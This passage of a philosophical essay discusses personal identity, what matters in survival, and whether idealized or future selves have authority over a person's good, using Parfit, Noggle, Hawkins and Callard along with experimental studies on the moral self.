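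Parfit sums up the argument in a formula, PI = R + U. PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause, and U means that R holds to only one person. U depends on what happens to somebody else. Whether the second transplant succeeds makes no difference to the relation between Parfit and the first patient, and he thinks that what matters most must lie in that relation. He concludes that R is what fundamentally matters in survival, and that identity matters mostly because R usually comes with it.

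Lewis wanted both R and identity to be what matters. He held that two people, C1 and C2, were present all along, sharing the same body and thoughts until the operation separated them, so nobody loses his identity. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, objects that this does not make the two relations coincide. C1's stage before the operation is R-related to C2's later life as well as to his own. If R is what matters in C1's survival, then C1 has what matters in C2's later life, even though that life will not be his.

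In a postscript to *Survival and Identity*, Lewis considers a case in which C1 dies soon after the operation and C2 lives for many years. Before the split they share a single desire to survive, and C1 does not seem to get what he wanted. Lewis answers that, because they share the desire, it can only be a desire that at least one of them survive, and this desire is fulfilled. His answer is consistent, but it gives up much of what made identity seem important, since C1's desire to survive is now fulfilled by someone else's survival.

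Other philosophers accept that identity is not what matters but still deny that division is as good as survival. Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, argues that at most one future person can preserve what matters, and lists several reasons others have given. For example, planning may presuppose a single future self who will carry out the plan, and it is unclear how two successors should share one person's property and obligations. Both are real drawbacks, but the second, at least, seems to make division inconvenient without making it resemble death.

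### Several idealized selves

Idealization could also branch, because whether Agnes keeps her faith, and with it her wish to keep the bakery, may depend on whether she reads theology or economics first. The idealized Agnes who keeps her faith and the one who loses it could be equally continuous with Agnes today.

If technicians divided Agnes and educated the two halves separately, the result would be two different women. They could not both be Agnes, and by Parfit's reasoning neither would be. If nobody ever divides her, it may be true that Agnes herself would have stayed devout if she had started with theology, and also true that she herself would have lost her faith if she had started with economics. Both can be true because each possible history contains only one successor to Agnes.

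Either way, the phrase "Agnes's idealized self" does not describe a single woman. Parfit's argument makes this easy to accept when the question is whom to care about. Someone about to divide can care about both successors and even make separate plans for them. Parfit imagines intending that one should roam the world while the other stays at home. But if two idealized selves give opposite advice about the bakery, Agnes cannot follow both, and she cannot use continuity to choose between them because both are equally continuous with her.

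### Concern that weakens with connectedness

If identity is not what matters, people need some other reason to care specially about their own futures. Parfit considers the Extreme Claim, that there is no such reason, and the Moderate Claim, that relation R provides one. He says he has found no argument that refutes either, but he develops the consequences of the Moderate Claim.

Sidgwick held the traditional view of prudence, that a rational person cares equally about every part of their future, apart from allowing for uncertainty. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, argues against this on the principle that it is not irrational to consider an important relation less important when it holds to a lower degree. Connectedness generally declines over long periods, so it is not irrational to care less about a distant future self. Parfit later gave up this argument because of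 an objection from Shelly Kagan. A defender of equal concern can say that connectedness within ordinary lives is an exception to the principle, and repeating the principle does not answer them.

The replacement argument in *Reasons and Persons* is more direct. Suppose that Agnes will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. Connectedness is one of her two reasons for caring about her future, and she will be much less connected to the woman who suffers the later pain. Parfit concludes that it cannot be irrational for her to care less about that pain. A critic could reply that connectedness gives its full reason for concern whenever it is above some threshold, and that it stays above that threshold in ordinary lives. This reply is fairly plausible for forty years of ageing, but much less plausible for a thousand years of thought.

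Defenders of equal concern also point out that all of Agnes's future is equally hers. Parfit compares this with the fact that all of someone's relatives are equally their relatives. In one sense, even the birds outside his window are as much his relatives as his children are, because they share an ancestor with him. But if he left most of his money to his children, his cousins could not demand equal shares on the grounds that they are equally his relatives.

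Parfit defends caring less about one's future self when psychological connections to it are weaker, but not merely because it is further away in time. Agnes now is about as connected to herself next month as to herself tomorrow, so this discount gives her no reason to put off a visit to the dentist. The fast-thinking Agnes, however, could be less connected to herself next year than anyone else is to themselves in old age.

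Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, points out that Parfit allows people to care less about future selves to whom they are less connected, but does not require it. Anomaly also defends Parfit against Christine Korsgaard, who argues that friendships, careers and projects take time, so anyone who pursues them has to regard herself as one agent throughout her life, whatever the metaphysical facts are. Anomaly replies that a project may last weeks and a friendship a few years, and that neither requires an agent who stays the same for a lifetime. Korsgaard's argument gives Agnes a good reason to identify with the woman who will repay next year's loan, but much less reason to identify with someone separated from her by a thousand years of thought who will have no interest in any of her projects.

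Losing psychological connections is not always bad. Parfit thinks it is too crude to say that half the normal connectedness would be half as good as ordinary survival, because it also matters what the person thinks of the features they lose and gain. He imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all memories of a wretched life. He would be less connected to the resulting person, but the improvements would outweigh that loss. But if all that gave his life meaning were the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner, he should dread merging with a Wagner-hating Conservative, because the resulting person would be tone-deaf and have no firm politics.

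This helps some idealizations more than others. Agnes might be glad to be rid of her bad temper and see the calmer woman as a better version of herself, but she would not be glad to lose her faith. In Parfit's account, the value of her relation to a later self depends on what she now thinks of that self's features, so the relation is not made more valuable by the later self's approval of having lost her faith.

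### Whether the relation needs a brain

Parfit believes that relation R matters whatever causes it. Gustafsson argues that no purely psychological version of this view is plausible, and begins by asking whether the chain of connections has to run in one direction through time.

Suppose that only memories count as psychological connections. Parfit describes a sleeping pill that leaves people awake for an hour but wipes out their memory of the second half-hour. Nobody in the morning will remember that half-hour, so no chain of memories leads forward from the person living through it to the one who wakes up. If special concern required such a chain, the person would have no more reason to care about tomorrow than if the pill were a fatal poison. That is absurd, because learning that the pill is a poison would be far worse news than learning that it causes a little forgetting.

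The obvious solution is to let the chain run backward in time as well as forward. It could then run from the drowsy person back to the same person before the pill, and from there forward to the morning. But a similar chain would link the two men in Parfit's case of division, running back from one of them to the original Parfit and forward to the other. Each would then have reason to care about the other's future as he cares about his own, even if they never met. Gustafsson finds this implausible, and most people would probably agree.

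Another solution keeps the chain running forward but counts lasting beliefs and desires as connections, since a pill that erases half an hour of memory leaves most of those in place. But beliefs also pass between people. Suppose one of the two men publishes a philosophical paper that convinces the other of many of the writer's most fundamental beliefs. The reader now has those beliefs because the writer had them. If any kind of cause counts, enough such connections would give the writer a special concern for his reader. Gustafsson thinks the only way to exclude these connections is to require the normal cause or something close to it, which involves the continued existence of a brain. What matters in survival would then be partly physical.

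This last step is the least secure. Copying a whole mind, memories included, differs from persuading someone with a paper, even though neither relies on a continuing brain, and Parfit's defenders might find a requirement that allows the first and excludes the second. Without such a requirement, the objection is a serious problem for idealized selves that exist only in a computer. A model of Agnes has many of her beliefs because she has them, but so does anyone she has persuaded. Gustafsson concludes that it is no longer clear whether uploading a mind would preserve what matters, even if the simulated brain were conscious. An Agnes who learns with her own brain does not face this difficulty.

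### Anticipation

Gustafsson instead favours *phenomenal continuity*, the continuity of a stream of experience. Weber develops a view of this kind in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*. During a waking day, each moment of experience flows into the next, as when someone watches a balloon drift across the sky. Dreamless sleep interrupts the stream, so Weber borrows a solution from Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne. On their account, today's stream continues yesterday's if whatever produced both, normally a brain, could have produced a single unbroken stream across the gap.

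Weber uses this relation to explain what it is to look forward to an experience or dread it. A person anticipates an experience when they imagine having it from the inside and assume that it is in their future and phenomenally continuous with their present experience. The experience need not be their own. Someone about to divide can anticipate waking up as either of the two resulting people. A man convinced that he is Joe Biden can anticipate Biden's flu shot. His concern for Biden is reasonable given what he believes, but misplaced, because no stream of experience connects them.

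People can also have reason to care about a future self whose experiences they cannot anticipate. Weber's examples are someone blind from birth who will be able to see tomorrow, and someone to whom surgeons will give a bat's ability to navigate by echoes. Neither can imagine the coming experiences, but both should care whether those experiences will be painful. The same applies to a future self with greater mental capacity. Agnes may be unable to imagine how a string quartet will sound to her once she can follow it, but that doesn't give her a reason to treat the woman who will hear it as a stranger.

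Weber's most important case is a person he calls Amnesiac. A zap to the brain removes all of someone's memories, beliefs and character traits but leaves their stream of consciousness uninterrupted. Parfit thinks we have no reason for self-interested concern about the resulting person. Weber thinks we do, and that anyone would rightly dread that person's torture. His argument rests mainly on this reaction. Parfit can dismiss it as a habit that suits ordinary life, where experience and psychology continue together, but the reaction is very strong. If Weber is right, Agnes has the same reasons to fear the final woman's pain whether that woman keeps fifty of Agnes's original features, ten, or none.

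### Concern and deference

Suppose that Amnesiac will wake up in Agnes's place tomorrow. On Weber's view, Agnes has good reason to make sure that Amnesiac is warm, fed and free of pain. It does not follow that she should find out what Amnesiac will think about bakeries and run today's business accordingly. Being *concerned* for someone means caring how their life goes, while *deferring* to them means letting their wishes help settle what you should do or what is good for you. The theories of Parfit, Gustafsson and Weber are about concern, but a full-information theory needs a reason for deference.

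A future self and an idealized self are easy to confuse because prudent people consider what they will want later. If Agnes knows that she will hate living by the sea when she is old, she has a reason not to buy a cottage there. Her future wishes count because somebody will be happy or miserable depending on whether they are met. An idealized Agnes who never exists will not have to live with any of Agnes's decisions and cannot be disappointed by them.

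Agnes would probably have reason to care about this woman if the woman were going to exist, as a defender might say, but reasons of this kind do not apply to people who will never exist. A childless man would have reason to save for his daughter's education if he had a daughter, but this gives him no reason to save for it now.

If Agnes will actually go through the idealization, there will be a later woman for her to care about. She might set aside money for the music lessons that woman will want. But this concern is meant to benefit the later woman, whereas a full-information theory is supposed to identify what is good for Agnes as she is now, so the advice she receives has to benefit her present self.

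Continuity also can't be enough to justify deference, since Agnes is continuous with the child who wanted to join a circus, and she need not defer to that child. The child knew less than Agnes does, while her idealized self knows more. If that difference explains why she should defer only to her idealized self, then much of the reason to defer is its knowledge, which a well-informed stranger could also have.

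Connectedness is a better basis for deference, at least in some cases. An Agnes who has learned that her supplier is cheating her still wants to save the bakery and has a better idea of how to do it. The actual Agnes has reason to follow her advice because it serves an aim they share. After twenty-two stages of learning, the final woman may know far more, but the wish to keep the bakery open may be one of the ninety features she has lost. The chain of strongly connected stages explains how that wish disappeared, but Agnes would still need to know what the woman learned that counts against it.

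## Values, projects and life story as the measure of who someone is

In the simplified model of gradual change, Agnes's taste in tea and her loyalty to her brother each count as one feature in a hundred, but hardly anyone thinks of people that way. Her brother might hardly notice if she stopped liking tea, but if she stopped caring about him, he might well say that he had lost his sister. Several philosophers have tried to work out which features matter most in such judgments. Their answers suggest that a theorist who idealizes Agnes may change only the features that matter little to who she is.

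### Which connections count most

Parfit named memories, intentions, beliefs and desires as psychological connections but said little about their relative importance. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), Max More largely accepts Parfit's view of identity and tries to address this omission. He lists memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects.

Memory comes last in More's ranking. He imagines having apparent memories of being Winston Churchill, including the speeches and the wartime decisions, while remaining timid and uninterested in politics. He thinks he would still be himself with some odd extra memories, because he would interpret them through his own character. Ordinary beliefs rank just above memories, since most of them come and go without affecting much else. Religions and ideologies are exceptions, but More regards them as mixtures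 of belief, value and emotional habit. Intentions get their importance from the beliefs and desires behind them. Abilities matter a lot in the short term, but over decades people neglect some and acquire others to suit their aims. Dispositions such as suspicion or cheerfulness last longer, partly because other people respond to them in ways that reinforce them. Lasting desires count for more than passing ones. Values and projects rank highest because they explain and organize many of the other features over long stretches of a life.

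More adapts a method from Stephen White for telling values from other desires. It involves an imaginary pill that lets you add, remove, strengthen or weaken any desire for something for its own sake. You could only choose on the basis of your other desires, since without any you would have no reason to prefer one result to another. An alcoholic's strongest desire may be for a drink, but if it conflicts with wanting to be healthy, keep a job and have lasting relationships, the alcoholic would remove it. For White, your values are the surviving desires that many of your other desires support, together with your commitments. A commitment is a desire that you want fulfilled even if you later lose it. More doubts that any commitment is completely unconditional, since someone who resolves never to lie to friends may later see that the rule hurts them.

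The distinction between commitments and other desires affects what Agnes loses if her idealized self no longer cares about the bakery. If she wants it to stay open only for as long as she cares about it, she loses nothing. But if she wants it to stay open even if she stops caring, losing the desire makes it less likely that she will get what she wants.

More also lists five signs that a trait is central to someone: many other traits depend on it, it operates in many areas of life, it resists change, it prevails when it conflicts with other traits, and the person would regard herself as fundamentally changed without it. Agnes's faith probably shows all five. Her temper is harder to classify because it may resist change, affect her at home as well as at work, and regularly override her good intentions, even though she would never say that losing it would make her a different woman. More accepts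 that a trait can be central by one of these standards and peripheral by another.

He also warns against using people's behaviour to judge how much they have changed. A CIA analyst who leaves to lobby for changes in education may spend his working day completely differently but still have the same fear for his ideal of American society. Similarly, Agnes could close the shop front and bake for restaurants without changing her values. It is less clear what selling the bakery would show. If she had kept it open only to provide for her brother, she might sell it for the same reason and share the money with him.

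More chose not to attach numbers to any of this, but an invented example shows how much the weighting could matter. Suppose Agnes has 70 beliefs and memories and 30 values, and each value counts five times as much as a belief or memory. The total weight is 70 + (30 × 5) = 220.

| What Agnes loses | Features left | Weight left |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of her 70 beliefs and memories | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 220 (about 73%) |
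| 27 of her 30 values | 73 of 100 (73%) | 85 of 220 (about 39%) |

If strong connectedness requires half of the total, counting and weighing give opposite answers in both rows. Any weight of three or more gives the same results, but with a weight of two Agnes would keep more than half in either case. The first row resembles an education that replaces nearly everything she thought she knew, and the second resembles a change of character in a woman who still remembers her whole past. On More's ranking, then, a theorist can correct a great many of Agnes's beliefs with little loss of connectedness, as long as the new beliefs do not change her values.

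These percentages measure how much of Agnes survives, not how much of the later woman comes from Agnes. If she kept all 100 features and acquired 900 more, she would have lost nothing, but her original features would make up only a tenth of the result. More would welcome a future in which his present traits survive as a small part of someone much grander. But if Agnes still loved the bakery and that love gave way to one of her new interests whenever the two conflicted, it would no longer be central by More's own standards. This is a particular risk when an idealization greatly increases someone's mental capacity, since she may acquire many interests without giving up any old ones.

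### Becoming the person you want to be

More thinks that even a careful measure of connectedness does not settle how much someone should care about a later self. He describes two futures several decades away. In both, you keep 40 percent of your present attributes, after weighting. In one, you have lost traits you dislike and gained the abilities and dispositions you wanted. In the other, your good nature and abilities have decayed, and you have qualities that would make you shudder now. You would surely be more willing to make sacrifices for the first person. More concludes that you may reasonably mind losing connectedness less when the change brings you closer to your ideal self. He adds that your approval does not change the degree of connectedness, so the person you would hate to become is as much a later stage of you as the person you would like to become.

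More's "ideal self", unlike the idealized self of full-information theories, is the person Agnes would be if she realized her own ideals. Those ideals need not be wise or kind. Someone else's ideal might be to become more intimidating. Agnes wants to be patient and does not want to lose her faith, so an idealization that makes her patient but takes away her faith moves her toward her ideal in one respect and away from it in another. Yudkowsky's condition that character should change only in directions the person already wants would allow her to become patient but not to lose her faith.

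Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, uses personal ideals to defend full-information theories against Connie Rosati. One of Rosati's objections is that these theories identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Agnes wants to be more patient, a theorist who consults a more patient version of her is taking seriously something she already wants. This is a good defense of changes the person already wants, but it does not justify changes she has never considered or would oppose.

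Beaulieu also argues that the changes in motivation that come with full information would be beneficial. This claim needs some standard of benefit. If the changes count as beneficial because the fully informed self approves of them, a critic who doubts that self's authority has no reason to agree. If they are beneficial by some other standard, we can use that standard to learn something about Agnes's good without consulting her fully informed self.

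### Noggle's slope and his stopping point

In Noggle's series of cases, a shy singer and a lonely man without a cat each miss something that could enrich their lives, because of a condition that could change, such as shyness or ignorance. Idealization is hard to stop once it has begun, since someone who accepts one correction on those grounds needs a reason to refuse the next. The series ends with an ideal observer, an almost godlike being who must judge every option from the standpoint of every person Noggle could become, including a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi. Noggle cannot see how enough of him would be left in this observer for its preferences to matter to him as his own do. Defenders can say that the observer is only a picturesque way of combining many sets of informed desires, but Noggle replies that the desires would still come from imaginary people very different from him.

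One way to avoid the slope is to consider only the desires people actually have. Dave doesn't want a cat, but he wants company, and a cat would provide it. Noggle thinks this only hides the problem, because a cat satisfies Dave's desire for company only in a loose sense that ignores how he thinks of what he wants. Once a theorist allows that looseness, opera together with a musical education will satisfy someone's desire for good music. A man who wants a minor political career could even satisfy that desire by converting to racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan. To exclude this, the theorist would have to say which changes in a person are improvements, and that leads back to the ideal observer.

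Noggle blames the slope on a false comparison with knowledge. An inquirer has good reason to remove everything peculiar to their own point of view, because what is true for one person is true for everyone. But what makes one person well off may not make another well off. If a theorist tries to discover Agnes's good by removing everything particular to her, the result may no longer have much to do with her.

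Noggle's alternative begins by picturing the mind as a web. Convictions, central projects and core values lie near the middle and support much of the rest, while passing whims and everyday beliefs lie near the edge. The desires and convictions in the middle make up the core self. A change preserves what Noggle calls a person's *integrity* if it leaves them in place. He distinguishes integrity from numerical identity. If he became a neo-Nazi, he might still be the same physical individual, but he could not identify with the man he had become.

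Noggle can then avoid the slippery slope by giving correction a different purpose. The theorist corrects peripheral desires to bring them into line with the person's core desires, and so has no reason to correct the core itself. Dave's indifference to cats should be corrected because it conflicts with his deeper wish for companionship. The shy man's indifference to singing should be corrected only if singing would serve something he already cares about deeply. Leaving the core in place also makes it easier to say what the corrected person would want. After a complete conversion, it may be unclear which parts of the person remain to determine what they would want.

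Noggle admits that the core has no sharp boundary. He discusses Rosati's example of a man, whom he calls Randy, who has built his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Randy would like friends, but his principles make him rude and dogmatic. If friendship is also one of his core values, Randy has to give up part of himself whatever he chooses. Noggle thinks such a person can use the rest of his core to decide which part to keep. That decision falls between asking what would be good for Randy as he is and asking what kind of person he should be. Noggle compares the first question to asking what move to make in chess, and the second to asking whether to play chess at all.

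### The standpoint from which to measure change

Noggle borrows the distinction between integrity and numerical identity from Marya Schechtman, who separates the question of whether two individuals are the same from the question of what makes someone who they are. She answers the second with a narrative account of the self. Hawkins (2019) explains in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* that, on this account, a self consists in the story a person tells herself about her life, including what has happened to her and why. The story leaves out most events and keeps those, good or bad, that seem important or help to explain the others.

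A person's life story can stay coherent even when few of their values survive. *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (Barrette, 2008) gives the example of Saul, who persecuted Christians before his conversion on the way to Damascus. Saul reversed one of his central commitments, yet the persecution is essential to his later account of himself as an apostle. The idealized Agnes who sees her attachment to the shop as grief that went on too long could similarly keep her father's death and her years in the bakery in her story, though she would understand them differently.

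But Saul told his story afterwards, and on the morning he set out for Damascus he would probably have found it absurd or horrifying. The actual Agnes may feel the same about a story in which she outgrows her faith. If a coherent account by the later self is enough, then very few changes are too great for someone to remain the same person, because people who have changed are usually good at explaining why. Even the woman whose mind an AI rebuilt overnight might qualify, since she would seem to remember learning gradually. A narrative theorist can reject her story because it is false, but must still decide whether a true story has to make sense to Agnes now or only to the woman at the end.

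Robert Nozick's *closest-continuer theory*, which Barrette examines in detail, seems at first to favour the present self. A continuer is someone whose properties grow out of yours, or who is produced or explained by your having had your properties. You are identical to your closest continuer, as long as that continuer is close enough. How close a continuer is depends on the features you care about most, so a person who values health gives more weight to health when deciding which possible future self would be her.

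This offers a way to choose between two idealized selves that are equally continuous with Agnes. If one keeps her faith and the other loses it, the devout one is closer by Agnes's standards, other things being equal. Parfit's view provides no such tiebreaker. But Nozick also allows people to change their standards. He thinks some decisions give new weight to the reasons that support them, roughly as a court's decision can set a precedent for later ones. After such a decision, a person may measure closeness by features that used to mean little to them.

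Barrette tests this with the case of a Jewish man in the Holocaust who can save his family only by persuading the Nazis that he is one of them, but who cannot lie convincingly. He makes himself into a real Nazi, and no longer cares about his religion or his family. The man he has become is very distant from him by his old standards, but exactly the right sort of person by his new ones. Barrette thinks Nozick's theory seems to imply that he is the same person after any radical change of this kind, and finds that implausible.

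Barrette proposes that a radical change preserves the person to the extent that the change is valuable, using Nozick's idea that value is the unification of diverse things. This may distinguish Saul from the man who became a Nazi, but it gives little help to a theorist who defines Agnes's good as what her idealized self would want. The theorist would need to know that the changes were valuable before treating the idealized self as Agnes, and so could not use that self's wishes to establish their value.

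### How far the limit works

Hawkins's definition of radical change helps test the proposal that an idealization may correct what is peripheral to a person but must leave the core unchanged. She defines radical change, which comes in degrees, as a change in several of a person's core values or in some deeper feature of their psychology, such as a basic personality trait. A change in a deeper feature will usually alter the person's values too.

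Telling Agnes about her supplier or giving her a month's worth of reflection in an afternoon is not a radical change. Making her impartial and removing her faith is radical by both parts of the definition. Giving her enough sympathy to know how her shouting feels to the girl at the counter falls somewhere in between. A small increase would probably leave her faith and her loyalty to her brother intact, so Noggle could allow it. But if sympathy changed how she dealt with everyone she met, Hawkins would count it as a deeper psychological change, even before it altered any of her values. The limit is clear in easy cases and becomes uncertain at about the point where idealization becomes controversial.

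A core belief can also be false. Agnes, for example, might organize twenty years of her life around the belief that her father wanted her to keep the bakery, then find a letter in which he hoped she would sell it and go back to school. The theorist has the same reason to correct her as to correct the man who reaches for bleach, although her mistake is much more central to her life. Noggle can handle this case if a more basic concern underlies the belief. If Agnes keeps the bakery open out of devotion to her father, correcting her mistake about what he wanted serves that devotion.

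Religious faith may not rest on anything more basic. Noggle counts religious and political convictions as part of the core, along with some scientific and metaphysical ones. If Agnes's faith is mistaken, the mistake stays in place under his limit, and her good is judged partly by it. He points out that appealing to an ideal observer would probably not persuade her anyway, because she thinks her faith is true and so will expect an ideal observer to share it. This explains why she would resist the correction, but it doesn't show that leaving the mistake alone is better for her.

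Susan Babbitt, whom Noggle cites, raises a harder problem. She argues that some people cannot recognize their own good unless an experience transforms them. One of her examples, from the philosopher Thomas Hill, is a wife who takes pride in deferring to her husband in everything. Babbitt thinks that giving the wife more facts may not help, because the wife considers them as someone who scarcely regards her own interests as important. In such cases, oppression may have produced the core that Noggle's limit protects.

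One of Noggle's two possible replies uses his distinction between a life that is good for the person living it and a life that is better in some other way. He allows that a complacent bigot may have more well-being than a reformer whose life is full of conflict, though the reformer's life is more worthwhile. He could likewise say that independence would make the wife's life more admirable without making it better for her. But most people who object to her situation think it is bad for her, not merely that her life could be more admirable.

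A better reply begins with Noggle's suggestion that some core desires, including those for love, achievement and self-esteem, are probably innate. If the wife wants self-esteem and her deference prevents her from having it, her core is in conflict, as Randy's is. A theorist could then appeal to one part of her core against another. But Noggle would let the rest of a person's core settle such a conflict, and most of hers may support deference. To give priority to her desire for self-esteem, the theorist needs a reason to think it more important than all her other core desires.

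### Sharon and Chloe

Hawkins describes a change to the core that seems good for the person who undergoes it. Sharon is a painter with recurring severe depression, which interrupts her work and damages her relationships. She has come to see the illness as something she must endure to be creative, and is even a little proud of it. A drug would end the depression, but it would also change her personality and many of her values, and she would give up painting. She doesn't want to take it. Hawkins stipulates that if Sharon took the drug, she would find other work just as fulfilling, form lasting relationships, and regard the change as an excellent choice.

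Hawkins expects most readers to agree that the drug would be good for Sharon. If they are right, a change to the core self can improve someone's life even if they see nothing good in it beforehand. A theory based only on Sharon's current core self would probably miss this. Noggle could look for a hidden conflict between her self-image and her wish for love, but the case does not depend on her having one.

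Hawkins discusses the case of Chloe, who has a reasonably good life. A scientist offers her a "magnificent alteration" that would erase her memories, beliefs and values and give her a new personality, adjusted to produce the greatest possible well-being. Hawkins shares the common reaction that this would not be good for Chloe, even if the altered woman were happier. She thinks numerical identity doesn't explain the reaction, because Chloe would survive. As with Weber's Amnesiac, Chloe would have good reason to fear the altered woman being tortured.

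Appealing to character doesn't clearly distinguish Sharon's case from Chloe's either. Chloe would certainly become a new self, but by several accounts Sharon might too. She would lose many of her central values, and she might have to abandon the story that her depression made her deeper than other people. Hawkins objects that theorists of the self rarely say how much change is too much. She doubts that we can trust any such theory to permit Sharon's change while ruling out Chloe's.

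Hawkins explains the difference by how hard it is to start again. After a radical change, a person may need new friends, a new career and projects, and these take years to build. Sharon is young, and her illness is already damaging her relationships, so the gain outweighs what she would lose. Chloe has more to lose, and her new life would have to be extraordinarily good to make up for it. This is plausible for real decisions, but it may not fully explain the reaction to Chloe. If the scientist could also provide loving friends and an absorbing career by the next morning, many people would probably still tell Chloe to refuse.

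The burdens of starting again, such as finding new friends, matter even less for an idealized self who never exists, because nobody has to bear them. Hawkins's explanation can count against actually turning Agnes into someone else, but not against asking what that other woman would want.

Hawkins holds that what is good for someone at a time depends on the person and the world at that time. In her view, the drug is good for Sharon because of the life she would go on to have, not because either the present or the medicated Sharon wants it. Sharon's case therefore does not show that the medicated Sharon's wishes have special standing for the present Sharon. A defender of Noggle's limit could deny that they do and still accept that the drug would improve her life. But the defender would then have to give up the claim that a person's core desires determine what is good for her.

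### Working toward values one does not yet hold

People often change their core values, sometimes deliberately. Galen Strawson's work suggests a puzzle about how this is possible. If my new values follow from the ones I already have, I am only working out what I valued all along. If they don't, I seem to have acquired them by luck or through someone else's influence rather than created them. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that philosophers' usual models of how people shape themselves cannot escape this dilemma. She finds the assumption behind these models in Noggle's later description of a self that "evolves according to its own internal logic". Noggle contrasts this authentic development with changes caused by brain injuries or sinister surgery.

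Callard's alternative is *aspiration*, in which someone works toward a value she only partly grasps. A woman who wants to love classical music may arrange to meet a friend at a concert so that she cannot back out, and then pinch herself to stay awake. She already has some sense that the music is worth hearing, but cannot yet say what is good about it. Pinching herself makes sense only as a step toward becoming someone who can appreciate the music without doing so.

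In ordinary self-improvement, a person judges her later self by her present values. A man who resolves to stop smoking, for example, can criticize himself tomorrow for breaking the resolution. In Callard's account, an aspirant instead treats her later self as the standard and hopes that this later self would approve of her. A woman's early interest in music still leads to her later love of it, but it is the later appreciation that justifies her early efforts.

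Noggle and Callard both compare changing oneself to rebuilding a boat at sea, an image from Otto Neurath. The sailors have to stand on some planks while they replace others. Noggle uses the image for people like Randy, who question part of their core while relying on the rest. Callard points out that the finished boat need not resemble the old one. A crew could turn a rowboat into a large warship without ever reaching land, and people can likewise arrive at values that their old ones did not imply.

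This gives Agnes a reason to defer to her later self that continuity could not provide. If she is trying to love music, she has a reason to care what the music-loving Agnes would think of her efforts, because she has taken that Agnes as her standard. One could object that the music itself guides her, and that any expert could judge her progress. Callard answers that pinching oneself counts as a response to the value of music only because of the fuller response it is developing into. So the later self is important for explaining what Agnes is doing, though a good teacher might still give her better advice.

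Aspiration connects a person to only some of their idealized selves. David, who has no feeling for music, has no reason to defer to a music-loving version of himself unless he has begun to want to become that person. Agnes is not trying to lose her faith, so aspiration does not connect her to a version of herself without it. Callard also thinks aspirants must come to understand a value for themselves, whereas a patient can leave medical knowledge to a doctor. A theorist therefore cannot make Agnes an aspirant just by describing a wiser version of her.

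Even genuine aspiration can go wrong. A recruit to a cult may begin with an inkling of something valuable, imitate the older members and struggle with his doubts. Years later, he may say that this was what he had been looking for. Callard describes aspiration as learning, but it is learning only if the value is real, and the later self's satisfaction does not prove that the value is real.

Callard's account could help explain how Babbitt's deferential wife might change. Callard notes that aspirants often struggle against the message that a certain kind of value is "not for you", which many have come to believe. If the wife has felt even a little pleasure in deciding something for herself, she could begin to work toward self-respect without knowing where it would lead. The independent woman she might become would then have some standing for her, although the change conflicts with most of her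 present core. If she has never felt such pleasure, she has not begun to aspire to that woman's life. A theorist could still think the life would be better for her, as Hawkins thinks about Sharon's, but would need a reason that does not depend on what the wife now wants.

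## Experiments on which changes make someone a different person

More ranked memory below values, and Noggle put core values at the centre of the self. Both relied on their own judgments about imagined cases. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have since put similar cases to several thousand people, whose answers broadly support both views. People are also more willing to say that someone is still the same person after a change for the better than after a change for the worse, which could help the full-information theorist.

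### Moral traits compared with memory

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car crash. Each participant read one of five endings, in which Jim was just as before or had lost his ability to recognize objects, his memories, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants then rated the claim that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The averages were 2.3 for the unchanged Jim, 2.7 for lost object recognition, 3.7 for lost memories, 3.7 for lost desires and 4.8 for lost conscience. The last average is slightly above the neutral midpoint of 4, and the others are below it.

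In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person taking it, from 0 to 100 percent. Losing empathy scored 64, losing cherished memories of time with one's parents 53, and forgetting how to ride a bike 20. Losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69, compared with 19 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity mainly because they connect people with one another. They also found that moral traits took priority when 118 people chose which traits of a reincarnated person had probably survived. Participants picked honesty in 89 percent of the trials that tested it and intelligence in 38 percent of the trials that tested that trait.

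All these questions were about somebody else. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people might care more about memory in their own case, since someone who loses their memories may feel the loss more than their friends do. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, tested this by asking people about themselves. In their first study, with 292 participants, one group imagined changes to forty of their own characteristics, without being told whether the changes were good or bad. They rated each change from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). The table compares their average ratings with those from the pill study and from another Strohminger and Nichols study, in which 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years.

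| What changes | A pill removes it | An old friend has changed | I change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 | 48 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 36 | 26 |
| Perception | 38 | 30 | not asked |

The three studies used different questions and lists of traits, so small differences between columns mean little. But moral traits come first in every column, and people gave their own memories the lowest score of all. If these answers are a guide, David could come to love music without seeming very different, since a friend's new liking for classical music scored 36. Agnes would seem more different if she lost her faith, since religious piety scored 52 in the pill study.

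FORRT, a research organization that catalogues replications, lists a successful replication of this result by Feldman and Wong (2025), who also compared morality with ideology and religion. It is less certain that morality itself explains the result. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose asked participants about Stanley, a hacker of bad character who is injured in an accident, and separately varied whether he kept his purpose in life and whether he kept his moral character. Across three studies, they found that purpose directly affected judgments of identity but morality did not. If they are right, an Agnes who no longer cared about the bakery might seem like a different woman even if she were as honest and kind as ever.

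### Families of patients

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real changes caused by illness rather than hypothetical cases in which someone receives another person's brain tissue. They surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients, mostly spouses. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a motor neurone disease that mainly affects movement.

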